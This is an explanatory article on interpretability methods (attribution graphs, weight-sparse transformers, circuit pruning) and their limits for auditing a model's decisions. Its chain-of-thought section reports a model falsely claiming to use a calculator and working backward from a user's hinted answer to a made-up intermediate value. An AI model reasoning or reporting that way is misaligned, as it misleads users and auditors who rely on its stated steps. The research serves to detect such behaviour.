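Here $a_s$ is the activation of the source. The decoder vector $W_{\text{dec},s}$ is what the source writes at each layer, and the encoder vector $W_{\text{enc},t}$ is the direction that activates the target. The matrix $J^{\blacktriangledown}$ sums every path from source to target through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. The target's input before its threshold is the sum of its incoming edges.

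Suppose a "high risk" feature in the loan example receives 1.5 from a feature for the applicant's debt, −0.4 from one for her income and 0.9 from an error node, for a total input of 2.0. If its threshold is 1.2, the feature is active. But the two readable features contribute only 1.1, so it would be inactive without the error node. The graph would then connect the debt to the refusal but leave a decisive part of the connection unexplained.

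### From millions of edges to a diagram

An attribution graph contains the active features, the tokens of the prompt, the error nodes and the most likely outputs. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers prune the graph. They take the absolute value of each edge and rescale the edges into each node to sum to 1. If $P$ is the resulting matrix, the influence of one node on another along paths of any length is

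$$B = P + P^2 + P^3 + \dots = (I - P)^{-1} - I$$

By default, pruning keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, and then the edges responsible for about 98% of what remains. This removes about 90% of the nodes and 99.8% of the edges. On a prompt about an acronym, the default setting kept 55 nodes and a looser one kept 236. When a decision is close, the discarded 20% of the influence could include the part that determined the outcome.

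The researchers do the rest by hand, labeling each feature and grouping those that play the same role into "supernodes". When the 18-layer model had to abbreviate "The National Digital Analytics Group", three features responded to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. The researchers grouped the three because only the word's first letter, D, mattered for the acronym. They tried to automate the grouping, but no method covered all the cases they needed.

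Labels can be wrong even for simple features. Ameisen and colleagues thought one feature represented any sum ending in 5, when it actually represented adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They noticed the mistake because they could plot the feature's activity on every sum of two numbers below 100. A feature that seems to represent financial risk can't be checked this way, because there is no complete list of inputs to test.

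### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku the Dallas question that Arora and colleagues later traced in Llama 3.1 8B, and Haiku answered "Austin". It might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the state's capital, or it might have memorised the answer from similar sentences in its training data.

In the graph, features for "Dallas" activate features for "Texas", and features for the word "capital" activate a "say a capital" group, which promotes the names of capitals in general. The "Texas" and "say a capital" groups both activate a group that promotes "Austin". There are also direct edges from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the graph contains both a two-step route and a shortcut.

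To test the two-step route, the researchers suppressed one group at a time in the original model. They had fixed the labels and groups before measuring the effects. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" mostly unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" but had little effect on "Texas". When the researchers suppressed "say a capital", the model continued with something other than a capital.

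The researchers then swapped the intermediate step. They used a second prompt, about the state containing Oakland, to find a group of "California" features. In the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". Similar swaps worked for places that are not US states, but needed stronger activations.

The swap is better evidence than the suppression. Damaging part of a network can change an answer for many reasons, but it is unlikely to produce the capital of the state the researchers inserted. The result shows that the model can use a representation of the state to choose the capital. It doesn't measure how much of the original preference for "Austin" came through "Texas" and how much through the shortcut. An auditor who found both a debt route and a religion route behind a refusal would need to know how much each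 contributed.

### How much the interventions prove

Some of a graph's predictions can hardly fail. When researchers change a feature, they freeze the attention patterns and clamp the MLP outputs up to a chosen layer, so the direct effect on the next feature follows from the same linear weights that produced the edge. Ameisen and colleagues point out that the informative tests measure later effects. If feature A activates B and B activates C, for example, researchers can test whether suppressing A weakens C and changes the output.

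The researchers also had some freedom in how they intervened. They usually chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect. Setting features to zero was often too weak to change the answer, so they set the features to negative multiples of their original values. They suspect they had to overcompensate because a group of features captures only part of a mechanism.

The graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer to "36+59=" has one path that computes the last digit and others that estimate the size of the sum. Suppressing the features for the final 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 to 9 for the last digit and kept the tens. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the final 9 should give 92, but the model answered 91. The graph correctly separates the last digit from the size of the sum, but it doesn't always predict the exact answer after features are suppressed.

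For a broader test, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts on the 18-layer model. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. They also made the same changes in the replacement model and the original and compared the results. One layer later, the effects in the two models pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction). The differences grew considerably over further layers, so a single step in a graph is more trustworthy than a long chain of steps.

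### When the written steps work backwards from a hint

Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs to compare what Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote in its chain of thought with what it had computed. In one problem, the model needed the square root of 0.64 and wrote that it was 0.8. This step matched the computation shown in the graph, which contained a path that started from the square root of 64.

Another problem required the cosine of 23,423, which the model cannot work out directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had no access to one. The graph contained no sign of a real calculation, and the researchers concluded that the model was guessing. They added that the method is incomplete and could have missed some calculation.

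In a third version, the user claimed to have worked out the final answer by hand and gotten 4. The model still had to find the cosine and multiply it by 5. It wrote that the cosine was 0.8. In the graph, this number came from the user's 4 and the upcoming multiplication by 5. The model had divided the user's answer by 5 to get a cosine that would produce it. The true cosine, with the angle in radians, is about 0.76, so someone who checked only the number might have taken 0.8 for careless rounding.

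The researchers suppressed the features for "4", "5" and "divide by 5", and each time the model's answer moved away from 0.8. When they changed the number in the hint, the model's written reasoning in the cosine problem always ended at the number the user had suggested, while in the square-root problem it reached the right answer regardless of the hint.

An auditor could have discovered the model's dependence on the hint by changing it, which requires no access to the network. The graph adds an account of how the hint entered the calculation on the original prompt, at a step where the text mentions only a cosine. An applicant would want this kind of evidence if a model wrote that her debts were too high but had worked backward from the refusal to that reason.

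However, the example is favourable to the method. Lindsey and colleagues call it somewhat artificial and already had a clear idea of what they would find. The graph also doesn't explain why the model used the hint. They suspect that features related to flattering the user direct attention to the hint, but the method takes attention patterns as given, so the graph can't show this.

### What stays out of the graph

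Lindsey and colleagues report that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even for these, the researchers describe only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. They warn that an audit with the current method would have a "very significant likelihood" of missing the computation that matters for safety. So if an auditor finds no path from religion to a refusal, that is only weak evidence that religion did not affect the refusal.

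Error nodes account for part of what an attribution graph leaves unexplained. In one graph for the 18-layer model, the researchers could trace 61% of the influence on the answer back to the words of the prompt through features. With separate transcoders for each layer, the share was only 37%. The gaps can be much larger for unusual text. When Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request for malware written in scrambled letters, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. The graph contained features related to refusal but no readable path from the request to them.

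An attribution graph also leaves out inactive features, although their inactivity can explain the answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, and features for familiar names suppress them. If the model invents a fact about someone, the researchers need to know why the "can't answer" features were inactive, but a standard graph contains only active ones. They found the relevant features by comparing a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about an invented "Michael Batkin", although the method otherwise avoids using a contrasting input.

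A feature can also represent something too narrow. The researchers collected twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them, so even a reworded question may have a graph made up of different features. Reading a graph also takes a lot of time, and some researchers train classifiers on attribution graphs instead.

Because attention patterns are frozen, the graph shows what an attention head carried from one position to another, but not why the head attended to that position. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "B" when asked what year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The graph traced this answer to features on the tokens after "(B)" and to others that promote the letter. It does not show how the model recognised 1945 as the right year, because the model made the choice by attending to that option. If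 a loan model has to choose between "(A) approve" and "(B) reject", the graph might likewise not show why it chose one over the other.

Freezing attention can reverse the result of an experiment. Lindsey and colleagues studied a prompt that tricked the model into starting a dangerous answer. The model then broke off and started a new sentence with "However". When they set the "new sentence" features to zero with attention frozen, the model mostly refused outright, without the "However". When they let attention respond to the change, the model continued the dangerous answer.

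### Tracing attention

An attention head decides where to look by comparing two vectors. It computes a query from the position that receives information and a key from each position it might draw on, and a better match gives a higher attention score. If the stream at each position is written as a sum of features, the score splits into contributions from pairs of features:

$$\text{score}(p,q) = x_p^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_q \approx \sum_i \sum_j f_i(p)\, f_j(q)\; d_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, d_j$$

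Here $f_i(p)$ is the activation of feature $i$ at position $p$, $d_i$ is its direction in the stream, and $W_{QK}$ is a fixed matrix specific to the head. A pair can raise or lower the score. Ameisen and colleagues had proposed this approach but worried about the number of pairs. With 235 active features at each of two positions, a single head has about 55,000 pairs, and several heads may be involved.

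A preliminary study in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (November 2025) used such pairs to explain wrong answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers wrote 129 two-option multiple-choice questions and paired each with a statement that the user intended to do harm with the answer. The model answered every question correctly without the statement, but its accuracy fell to 48.1% with it, about what guessing would give.

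The researchers found that Claude 3.5 Haiku failed when it selected an answer, before any late layer could switch from the right option to the wrong one. In about 93% of the cases, the model's "correct answer" features were still more active on the correct option than on the wrong one, so the model usually still distinguished the right option. But the heads that normally carry the correct option forward no longer attended to it reliably.

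The pairs of features suggested a cause. One feature is usually active when the model declines a harmful request and offers an alternative. Its interaction on the query side with features for harmful content on the key side lowered the attention score. At one of these heads, the interaction was 3.4 standard deviations below the average of 1,000 random pairs. The refusal feature had almost no interaction with the "correct answer" features, although the researchers had thought such an interaction would be a natural explanation.

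Suppressing the refusal feature brought accuracy back to 93%. Suppressing it only in the queries of some middle-layer heads had the same effect, which is good evidence that the feature works through attention. Weakening one of the harm features on the correct option did not consistently restore the answer, but strengthening it on the wrong option raised accuracy to 81%. The researchers suspect that the model's assessment of harm is spread over many layers. They also found interactions with reconstruction errors that they could not explain.

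An auditor could use this kind of result to tell whether a model lacks the right answer or has it but fails to give it. However, the researchers started from heads whose function they already knew and tested a short list of explanations on many similar questions. They examined feature pairs at these heads but did not build a complete attribution graph for any single answer. Before its later training, the model got every question right even with the harmful statement, so the behaviour seems to come from that training. The researchers do not know which training examples produced it.

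## Can models be trained so that their circuits are small enough to read?

Attribution graphs are readable because researchers replace part of the model, but the replacement leaves errors and fixed attention patterns that the graph can't explain. To avoid this replacement, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers from scratch with almost all weights set to zero, so that a person could trace the connections among the models' own neurons and attention heads.

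In an ordinary, or dense, transformer, every neuron takes input from every channel (a single number) in the residual stream. In a weight-sparse transformer, each neuron has nonzero connections to only a few channels. Spreading one concept over many neurons and channels would use up scarce connections, so training tends to keep the concept in a few of them.

### Training with few connections

The models resemble GPT-2 and learned from Python code that OpenAI had generated with two GPT-4 models. Most have eight layers and 2,048 residual channels. An ordinary training step adjusts every weight a little. Gao and colleagues then keep only the $k$ largest entries of each weight matrix $W$, ignoring their signs, and set the rest to zero:

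$$W \leftarrow \text{Top}_k(W + \Delta W)$$

Here $\Delta W$ is the adjustment from the training step. It covers every weight, including those at zero, so a zeroed weight can become nonzero again if its next adjustment is large enough. $k$ starts at the number of weights in the matrix and usually shrinks over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero at the end. The researchers also set the smaller activations to zero, leaving about one in four nonzero.

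At a fixed model size, having fewer nonzero weights gave smaller circuits but a worse pretraining loss, which measures how well the model predicts the next token of its training text. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant improved both circuit size and loss, because it spread the same number of connections over more neurons and channels. Training for longer improved the predictions but generally made the circuits larger.

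### Pruning the model to one task

The researchers wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of Python. In one, the model has to open a file for reading or writing, depending on the file's name. In another, it has to write `enumerate` or `range`, depending on whether a loop has two variables or one.

To find the circuit for a task, they learn a mask, which is a switch for every node in the model. Node $i$ has a parameter $\tau_i$, and the switch $H(\tau_i)$ is 1 if the parameter is positive and 0 otherwise. A node that is switched off keeps its average activation over the pretraining text. Training leaves the model's weights alone and adjusts only the parameters of the mask, to minimise

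$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(\tau) + \lambda \sum_i H(\tau_i)$$

The first term is the task loss, and the second is the number of nodes in the circuit multiplied by a constant $\lambda$, which sets the penalty per node. A switch that jumps from 0 to 1 has no useful gradient, so the backward pass uses the slope of a smooth S-shaped curve instead. The learned masks gave much smaller circuits than the older method of ranking nodes by gradient-based scores.

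Gao and colleagues then take the smallest circuit that reaches an average loss of 0.15. The loss on one prompt is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the circuit gives the right token. Since $e^{-0.15} \approx 0.86$, the circuit typically gives the right token a probability of about 0.86. Guessing evenly between two tokens would give a loss of 0.69. Because the loss is averaged over prompts, a circuit can also reach 0.15 by giving the right token a probability of 0.99 on 95 prompts out of 100 and only 0.06 on the other five.

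The target also differs from a faithfulness score because it measures how well the circuit does the task, rather than how closely it matches the model. If the full model gets a prompt wrong, the search favours a circuit that gets it right, which is a drawback for an auditor who wants to explain a mistaken refusal.

A sparse model's circuits had roughly one-sixteenth as many edges, averaged over the tasks, as those of a dense model with the same pretraining loss. Ablating a circuit while leaving the rest of the sparse model running made performance on the task collapse. Part of the sixteenfold difference arises because an edge is defined as a nonzero weight, so the same set of nodes has more edges in a dense model. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, counted nodes instead and still mostly found smaller circuits in sparse models, but also found that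 the pruned circuits can misrepresent what the model does.

A circuit that is sixteen times smaller can still be too large to read. The average circuits in Gao and colleagues' plots have hundreds or thousands of edges. The researchers chose three circuits that looked simple and spent about a day working through each by hand, which included removing nodes that hardly mattered but that the pruning had left in.

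### How a model closes a string

A Python string can open with a single or double quotation mark and has to close with the same one. The model should therefore complete `print("hello` with `")` and `print('hello` with `')`. For this task, Gao and colleagues found a circuit with 12 nodes and 9 edges.

The circuit starts in the first MLP, at the token that opens the string. Two neurons each take input from one residual channel. One neuron is active on double quotes and the other on single quotes. This part of the circuit has four nodes (two channel inputs and two neurons) and two edges.

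Both neurons then write to the same two residual channels, which adds two nodes and four edges. If $d$ is the activation of the double-quote neuron and $s$ that of the single-quote neuron, the channels hold roughly

$$\text{quote detector} = d + s, \qquad \text{quote type} = d - s$$

with the exact weights left out. The first channel is positive on either kind of quote, so it marks where the string began. The second is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.

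The remaining six nodes and three edges belong to an attention head in layer 10. The head uses the quote detector as its key and the quote type as its value, the information it carries forward. Its query at the last token is a positive constant, so the head attends to the opening quote, copies the quote type to the last position and writes the result to another channel there. A positive number in that channel promotes `")` and a negative one promotes `')`. The six nodes are the head's two channel inputs, query, key, value and output.

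The researchers tested the simplification that the query is constant. Replacing the query with a constant throughout the pretraining text raised the loss by 0.000026, compared with 0.000147 for setting the query to zero, so the constant captures most of the query's effect. They also found that the channel the head writes to was positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and close to zero elsewhere across the pretraining text, but they had picked this channel as a good example.

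The two neurons, the key and query channel and the value channel together have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. The other 32 may serve other purposes in other texts. Gao and colleagues think that 41 edges are few enough for someone to work out the circuit from its connections, without any prompts from the task.

A diagram like this could show an auditor which nodes have no direct connection on any input, because the weight between them is zero. An attribution graph can show this only for the prompt that the auditor has examined. If no edge ran into a "reject" neuron from anything that represents religion, the auditor would still have to follow the indirect routes, but there would be few enough to follow.

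### Predicting where a model will fail

The second circuit, for nested lists, is the one mentioned earlier that fails on long lists. It decides whether to close a list with `]` or `]]`. A flat list such as `[5, 3` needs one bracket, and the last row of a nested list such as `[[5, 3` needs two.

An opening bracket writes to three residual channels, and an attention head in layer 2 combines them into a single value that is high at every opening bracket. The head's query is almost zero, so the head attends equally to all earlier tokens and its output is an average:

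$$\text{depth} \approx \frac{\text{number of opening brackets}}{\text{number of tokens}}$$

multiplied by a constant. A second head, in layer 4, takes this depth as its query and compares it with a fixed threshold. If the depth is above the threshold, the head writes a signal that promotes `]]`.

Suppose the threshold is 0.07. After 20 tokens, a nested list with two opening brackets has a depth of 0.10 and a flat list with one has a depth of 0.05, so the circuit closes both correctly. But if the nested list runs to 40 tokens, its depth falls to 0.05 and the circuit closes it with a single bracket. The circuit can also close a flat list with two brackets. If a comment above the list contains a stray `[`, the text may have two opening brackets in 25 tokens, which gives a depth of 0.08.

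The full model made both mistakes. On long nested lists, its errors also tracked the activation of the depth channel, which fell as the list grew.

These results are better evidence for the circuit than the diagram is. Pruning selected the nodes because they did well on the task's own prompts, and the researchers then wrote a description that fitted those nodes. A model that counted open brackets correctly would give the same answers, so those prompts cannot distinguish counting from averaging. Long lists and stray brackets can, because the description implies that the model, with nothing ablated, will make a particular mistake on each, in opposite directions. Pruning did not select the circuit for making these mistakes, and correct answers would have counted against the description.

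Dense models of similar ability also fail on long lists, so that failure alone doesn't show that this circuit is responsible. The falling activation of the depth channel links the failure to the circuit more directly. The two predictions test the averaging step, not every node and edge in the diagram.

An auditor could use the same kind of test. If the circuit behind a refusal averaged a debt signal over the whole application, a longer personal statement with the same debts should make a refusal less likely. The auditor could check this by adding a few irrelevant paragraphs and submitting the application again.

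### What the diagrams leave out

The drawing of the bracket circuit has only 7 nodes and 4 edges, but its six channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network. The researchers also left out 11 attention channels in layer 3 and 48 neurons in layer 7, which have another 1,217 edges, because these parts seemed only to strengthen existing signals. They scaled up two of the remaining nodes to compensate.

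Gao and colleagues checked whether this was justified. Setting layer 3's contribution to the depth channel to zero raised the pretraining loss by 0.004, while replacing it with a multiple of layer 2's signal plus a constant raised the loss by only 0.0007. Layer 3 is therefore mostly redundant here, but about a sixth of its effect remains unexplained. They warn that this kind of rescaling can hide superposition, and they doubt that anyone could trace the bracket circuit without prompts from the task.

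The third circuit tracks whether a variable called `current` holds a set or a string. When the program first assigns the variable, one attention head copies its name to the token that shows its type. When the name appears again, a second head uses it to find that token and copies the type forward. The circuit uses seven attention channels with 100 edges in total, but the researchers could only partly separate its steps into nodes with clear meanings.

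Gao and colleagues do not claim that their circuits are fully faithful. A stricter test, causal scrubbing, replaces ablated nodes with values they take on other texts instead of with their average. It also swaps values that the explanation treats as equivalent. If a node is supposed to mean "inside a nested list", for example, any value it takes inside nested lists should work equally well. The circuits don't consistently pass this test. One reason is that some nodes carry information in how active they are, so an explanation has to cover their level of activity as well as when they are active. The depth channel is one such node, with different levels outside a list, inside a flat list and inside a nested one.

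### Bridges to an existing model

A lender is unlikely to use a small sparse model, so a circuit in one would help an auditor only if it corresponded to something in the dense model that made the decision. Gao and colleagues tried to train for this correspondence. They took a finished dense model and trained a sparse model with the same number of layers alongside it, connecting the two with what they call bridges. Before every attention block and every MLP, one map $f_i$ translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and another, $g_i$, translates the sparse model's activations back into the dense model's.

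Training penalises errors in these translations. It also uses hybrid runs, in which the dense model processes the text up to point $i$, the bridge translates its activations $h_i^{\text{dense}}$, and the sparse model finishes the calculation. The penalty is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{dense}\to\text{sparse}} = \sum_i \text{KL}\Big(y^{\text{dense}},\; S_{i}\big(f_i(h_i^{\text{dense}})\big)\Big)$$

where $y^{\text{dense}}$ is the dense model's prediction, $S_i$ is the part of the sparse model from point $i$ onwards, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far two sets of probabilities differ. A matching term covers runs that start in the sparse model and end in the dense one. Ideally, training would cover every possible mixture of sparse and dense layers, but the researchers used only runs that switch once.

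They then tested whether a readable node in the sparse model could steer the dense one. Suppose that a sparse channel has activation $a$ on the prompt and $a'$ on a contrasting prompt. The bridge turns the difference into a change in the dense model's activations:

$$\Delta h^{\text{dense}} = c\,(a' - a)\,g$$

where $g$ is the direction that the bridge assigns to the channel and $c$ is a strength between 0 and 1.

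The first test used the quotation task and two four-layer models. The researchers gave the dense model a double-quoted string and moved the sparse model's "quote type" channel towards its value for a single quote, and the dense model's probability of closing with a single quote rose steeply. In the second test, the prompt ended in `return True`, which a new line should follow. They moved a channel that tracks whether the line began with a word such as `while` or `if`. The dense model became more likely to write a colon, which is what should follow `while True`, though this effect was weaker than the first.

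The tests show that two channels in sparse models correspond to directions that influence a dense model's output. The researchers chose both channels by hand, and neither test shows that the dense model goes through the same steps as the sparse circuit. An auditor would need evidence of this before using a sparse model to explain a dense model's refusal. Gao and colleagues call the results preliminary. They suggest training a bridged model on one narrow kind of text that matters for safety, which would take fewer resources than covering everything the dense model can do.

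### What sparse training costs

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Most of the numbers in their matrices are zero, but current chips can hardly take advantage of this. An H100 gets most of its speed from units that multiply solid blocks of numbers, and nonzero weights scattered across a matrix don't form such blocks. These units perform about 989 trillion operations a second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. Training also calculates an adjustment for every weight, including the many that will return to zero. Gao and colleagues see room for improvement but conclude that models of this kind can never be as efficient as dense ones.

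Gao and colleagues also found it difficult to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters while keeping the circuits readable. Llama 3.1 8B has hundreds of times as many. When they announced their work on the AI Alignment Forum, Daniel Kokotajlo asked how it would extend to the goals and principles behind a model's important decisions, which presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels. The paper leaves this open. It says that automated interpretation might help with large circuits, but also that capable models might do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

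In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) try to obtain readable units from the weights of dense models that are already trained, which would save the compute needed to train a sparse one.

### Individual weights across the whole training text

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) looked for descriptions that hold everywhere, rather than explaining one task at a time. They set individual MLP weights to zero, one at a time, and recorded where in a large body of text the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote up to 100 candidate rules for those places, such as "the current token is `import` or `from`", each as a short Python function.

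To score a rule, they left the weight at zero except where the rule applied. If $L_0$ is the loss of the normal model, $L_\varnothing$ the loss with the weight at zero everywhere, and $L_f$ the loss with the weight restored only where rule $f$ holds, then

$$\text{recovery}(f) = 1 - \frac{L_f - L_0}{L_\varnothing - L_0}$$

A second number, the inverse, is calculated the same way, but with the weight restored only where the rule does not hold. A good rule has a high recovery and a low inverse. Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010. Restoring it only where the rule holds reduces the increase to 0.0001, so the recovery is 0.9. Restoring it everywhere else instead reduces the increase only to 0.0008, so the inverse is 0.2. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim required a recovery of at least 0.75 and an inverse of at most 0.25, and excluded rules that applied to more than half of all tokens.

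They tested four models: Gao and colleagues' model, two that Drori had trained on short stories (one sparse and one dense), and Pythia-70m, a small dense model. The table shows the share of nonzero weights whose rule passed on one new sample of text, and the share whose rule passed reliably across ten.

| Model | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 35.3% | 15.0% |
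| Drori, sparse | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The conference abstract of the same work, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, reports ranges that match the looser figures. Changing the language model that writes the rules also shifted the rates by up to about 30 percentage points. However, the sparse models did better than the dense ones in every version. Weights with a large effect on the loss were the easiest to describe, and about a quarter of them passed the strict test in the sparse models.

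The study also covered weights in the string-closing circuit, including one that keeps the model from closing a string too early. For that weight, a rule that could use only the current token scored −0.98, far below the 0.75 needed to pass, because a quotation mark looks the same whether it opens or closes a string. A rule that could also use the eight preceding tokens scored 0.83. For the neuron that detects double quotes, the rules describe separate uses in assignments, dictionary entries and documentation, although not all of these rules passed. They give some idea of what the 32 unused edges around the circuit might be for.

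A neuron can also do more than its simple label suggests. In Drori's sparse model, one neuron appears to detect verbs such as "said" and "whispered". Some of its input weights respond to those verbs, but others lower its activation on verbs such as "thought" and "believed", and others respond to punctuation, which an auditor who knew only the label would not expect.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's rules describe when a weight matters but not what it computes. A weight that matters only near words about debt might pass the test, but an auditor still wouldn't know whether it pushed the model towards refusal. The rules are also too simple to express something like "this word refers to a person", so the rates may underestimate how many weights have a clear role. Even so, most nonzero weights in the sparse models lack a reliable description.

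### Few active neurons instead of few weights

*Sparse Transformer* (October 2026) presents a five-layer model, trained on short children's stories, whose weights are dense but in which only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP can be active on any token. A language model used short descriptions of the neurons to judge which texts activate them. It was right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for neurons in a dense model with the same loss.

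The first circuit explains why the model continues "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to" with "eat". It contains 11 neurons, including one that responds to hunger, and has a faithfulness score of 0.95. The same search on 15 further prompts reached that score within 50 neurons for 14 of them. The median across all the prompts that reached it was 12 neurons.

Unlike Gao and colleagues' circuits, these explain single predictions, which is closer to what a loan applicant needs. But they include the redundant cases mentioned earlier. After "She brushed her hair and looked in the", three neurons are enough for a faithfulness score of 0.96 on "mirror", yet removing them leaves 91% of the word's original probability. The circuits also contain only MLP neurons and don't explain the attention heads that move information between them. None of the predictions was a close decision, since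 the model gave the expected word a probability of at least 0.8 on every prompt.

The model is also useful for checking the tools that researchers apply to dense models. Nobody knows the true features that a sparse autoencoder or a transcoder should find in a dense model, but here the neurons can serve as the reference. Researchers trained both kinds of network on the model's middle layer and compared what each neuron writes to the residual stream with the closest feature each network found. The average cosine similarity was 0.71 for the transcoder and 0.46 for the sparse autoencoder, where 1 would be a perfect match. This supports the use of transcoders in attribution graphs, but the transcoder's features still differed noticeably from the real neurons, even though it had the right number of features and the right number active at a time.

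## How can a circuit pass its tests and still be wrong?

Suppose four components determine how strongly a loan model prefers "reject". The first responds to the applicant's debt and adds 3 to the logit difference. The second responds to her income and subtracts 1. The third responds to a sentence about her religion and adds 4, and the fourth responds to the formal tone of her letter and subtracts 4. The total is 2, so the model rejects her application.

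A researcher then proposes a circuit that contains only the debt and income components. With religion and tone ablated, the logit difference is 3 − 1 = 2, the same as in the full model. With debt and income ablated instead, it is 4 − 4 = 0, the same as with everything ablated. The two standard scores are therefore

$$\text{Faithfulness} = \frac{2 - 0}{2 - 0} = 1, \qquad \text{Completeness} = \frac{0 - 0}{2 - 0} = 0$$

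These scores meet Arora and colleagues' definition of a perfect circuit. But if the applicant had left out the sentence about religion, the total would have been 3 − 1 − 4 = −2, and the model would have approved the loan. The circuit therefore omits a component that reversed the decision. This doesn't show up in either score because both tests treat religion and tone as a pair, and their effects cancel.

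Components in a real network can oppose each other, although their contributions do not simply add up. In GPT-2 Small, for example, some attention heads lower the score of the correct name in the IOI task. A search that rewards circuits for being small and scoring well can make the problem worse, because it favours circuits whose omitted parts happen to cancel out.

### A circuit for a task the model does not do

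Drori's replication of the weight-sparse results tested whether pruning can produce misleading circuits in practice. It used small transformers trained on short stories and a pruning method close to Gao and colleagues', which switches off nodes until only a small set that can do the task remains. In the simplest task, a sentence begins with "when", a name and an action, and the model must continue with "he" or "she".

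Drori then replaced the correct answers with nonsense. The circuit had to produce "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes with a loss below 0.05, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.95 for the nonsense answer. The real pronoun task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss.

Nobody had trained the model to give these answers. The search had created a new computation by selectively deleting parts of the model. Similarly, earlier studies had found that masking could make image models perform well even with random weights.

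Comparing the nonsense circuit with the full model would expose it, because the full model does not give the nonsense answers. On a real task, though, the model and the circuit may both answer correctly, and then a low loss can't show whether pruning isolated the model's method or assembled a different one. The nonsense task needed three times as many nodes, which is somewhat reassuring. A researcher could use such a task as a control and distrust any circuit that is not clearly smaller than the one for nonsense answers.

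### Nodes that change their roles

The circuits for the real tasks looked interpretable, but some of them worked differently from the full model. The pronoun circuit uses a single attention head, which in the full model attends strongly from the last token to the name. The circuit contains none of the head's query or key nodes, so there the head attends equally to every token. It still works because the remaining value nodes are strongly active on names and nearly inactive elsewhere, so an average over the sentence still conveys the name's gender. The diagram therefore leaves out how the full model finds the name.

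Individual nodes also represented different things in the circuit and in the full model. In a simplified version of IOI, the model reads a sentence such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" and has to continue with the pronoun that matches the first name. One node had negative activations on female names in the circuit but positive activations on male names in the full model. In the circuit, another node, at the last token, tracked the gender of the first name, but in the full model it did not depend on the first name. In a third task, a node separated questions from statements in the circuit but not in the full model.

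Pruning can change how a node activates because it alters the node's inputs. When the nodes before it are frozen at zero, it receives a signal it never received in training. Anyone who labels a node by its activations in the pruned model should therefore check the label against the full model, because the label may describe something that exists only after pruning.

The clearest failure came from testing the circuits on new sentences. Drori had pruned only on sentences in which the two names had opposite genders. On these, a circuit can always get the right pronoun by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. When the two names have the same gender, the second method always fails.

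The full model did well on same-gender sentences, giving the right pronoun a mean probability of 0.81 against the wrong one, so it could not have been relying on the second method alone. Drori ran the pruning 100 times with different random starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss of 0.15. Many of the resulting circuits gave the right pronoun a probability close to zero on same-gender sentences. They had passed the test they were selected for by a method that the model does not use. (That repeated runs can give different circuits is a problem in its own right.)

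The same confusion could arise with loan decisions. If every application in an auditor's dataset that mentioned religion also listed high debts, a circuit that detected religion would fit the refusals as well as one that detected debt.

### Small signals that normalisation makes large

Drori also found one way in which so few nodes can do so well. Before a transformer computes its logits, a normalisation layer divides the residual stream by its overall size. In the common version of this layer, a stream $x$ with $n$ channels becomes

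$$\frac{x}{s(x)}, \qquad s(x) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i^2}$$

Suppose ten nodes in the full model each write 2 units in the direction that favours the right word, and the stream has size 10. After normalisation, the signal is 20/10 = 2. A circuit with only two of these nodes writes 4 units, but pruning has also removed much of the rest of the stream. If the stream's size has fallen to 2, the normalised signal is again 4/2 = 2. The circuit then seems to account for the whole preference, although it contains only a fifth of the signal present before normalisation.

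The remedy is to freeze the scaling, so that the circuit divides by the size recorded in the full model. In the example, the signal would then be 4/10 = 0.4. When Drori did this, the circuits needed to reach a given loss became much larger. Freezing also improved the results on same-gender sentences for the larger of two models but made them worse for the smaller one, so normalisation is only part of the explanation.

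Gao and colleagues make another adjustment of this kind in their own pruning. After choosing the nodes, they fit a scale and a shift to the circuit's final logits, because a pruned model's probabilities are often poorly calibrated. They write that they don't know whether this is principled in general. Scaling can turn a weak preference into a confident one, so the loss after scaling does not show how strong the circuit's preference was before it.

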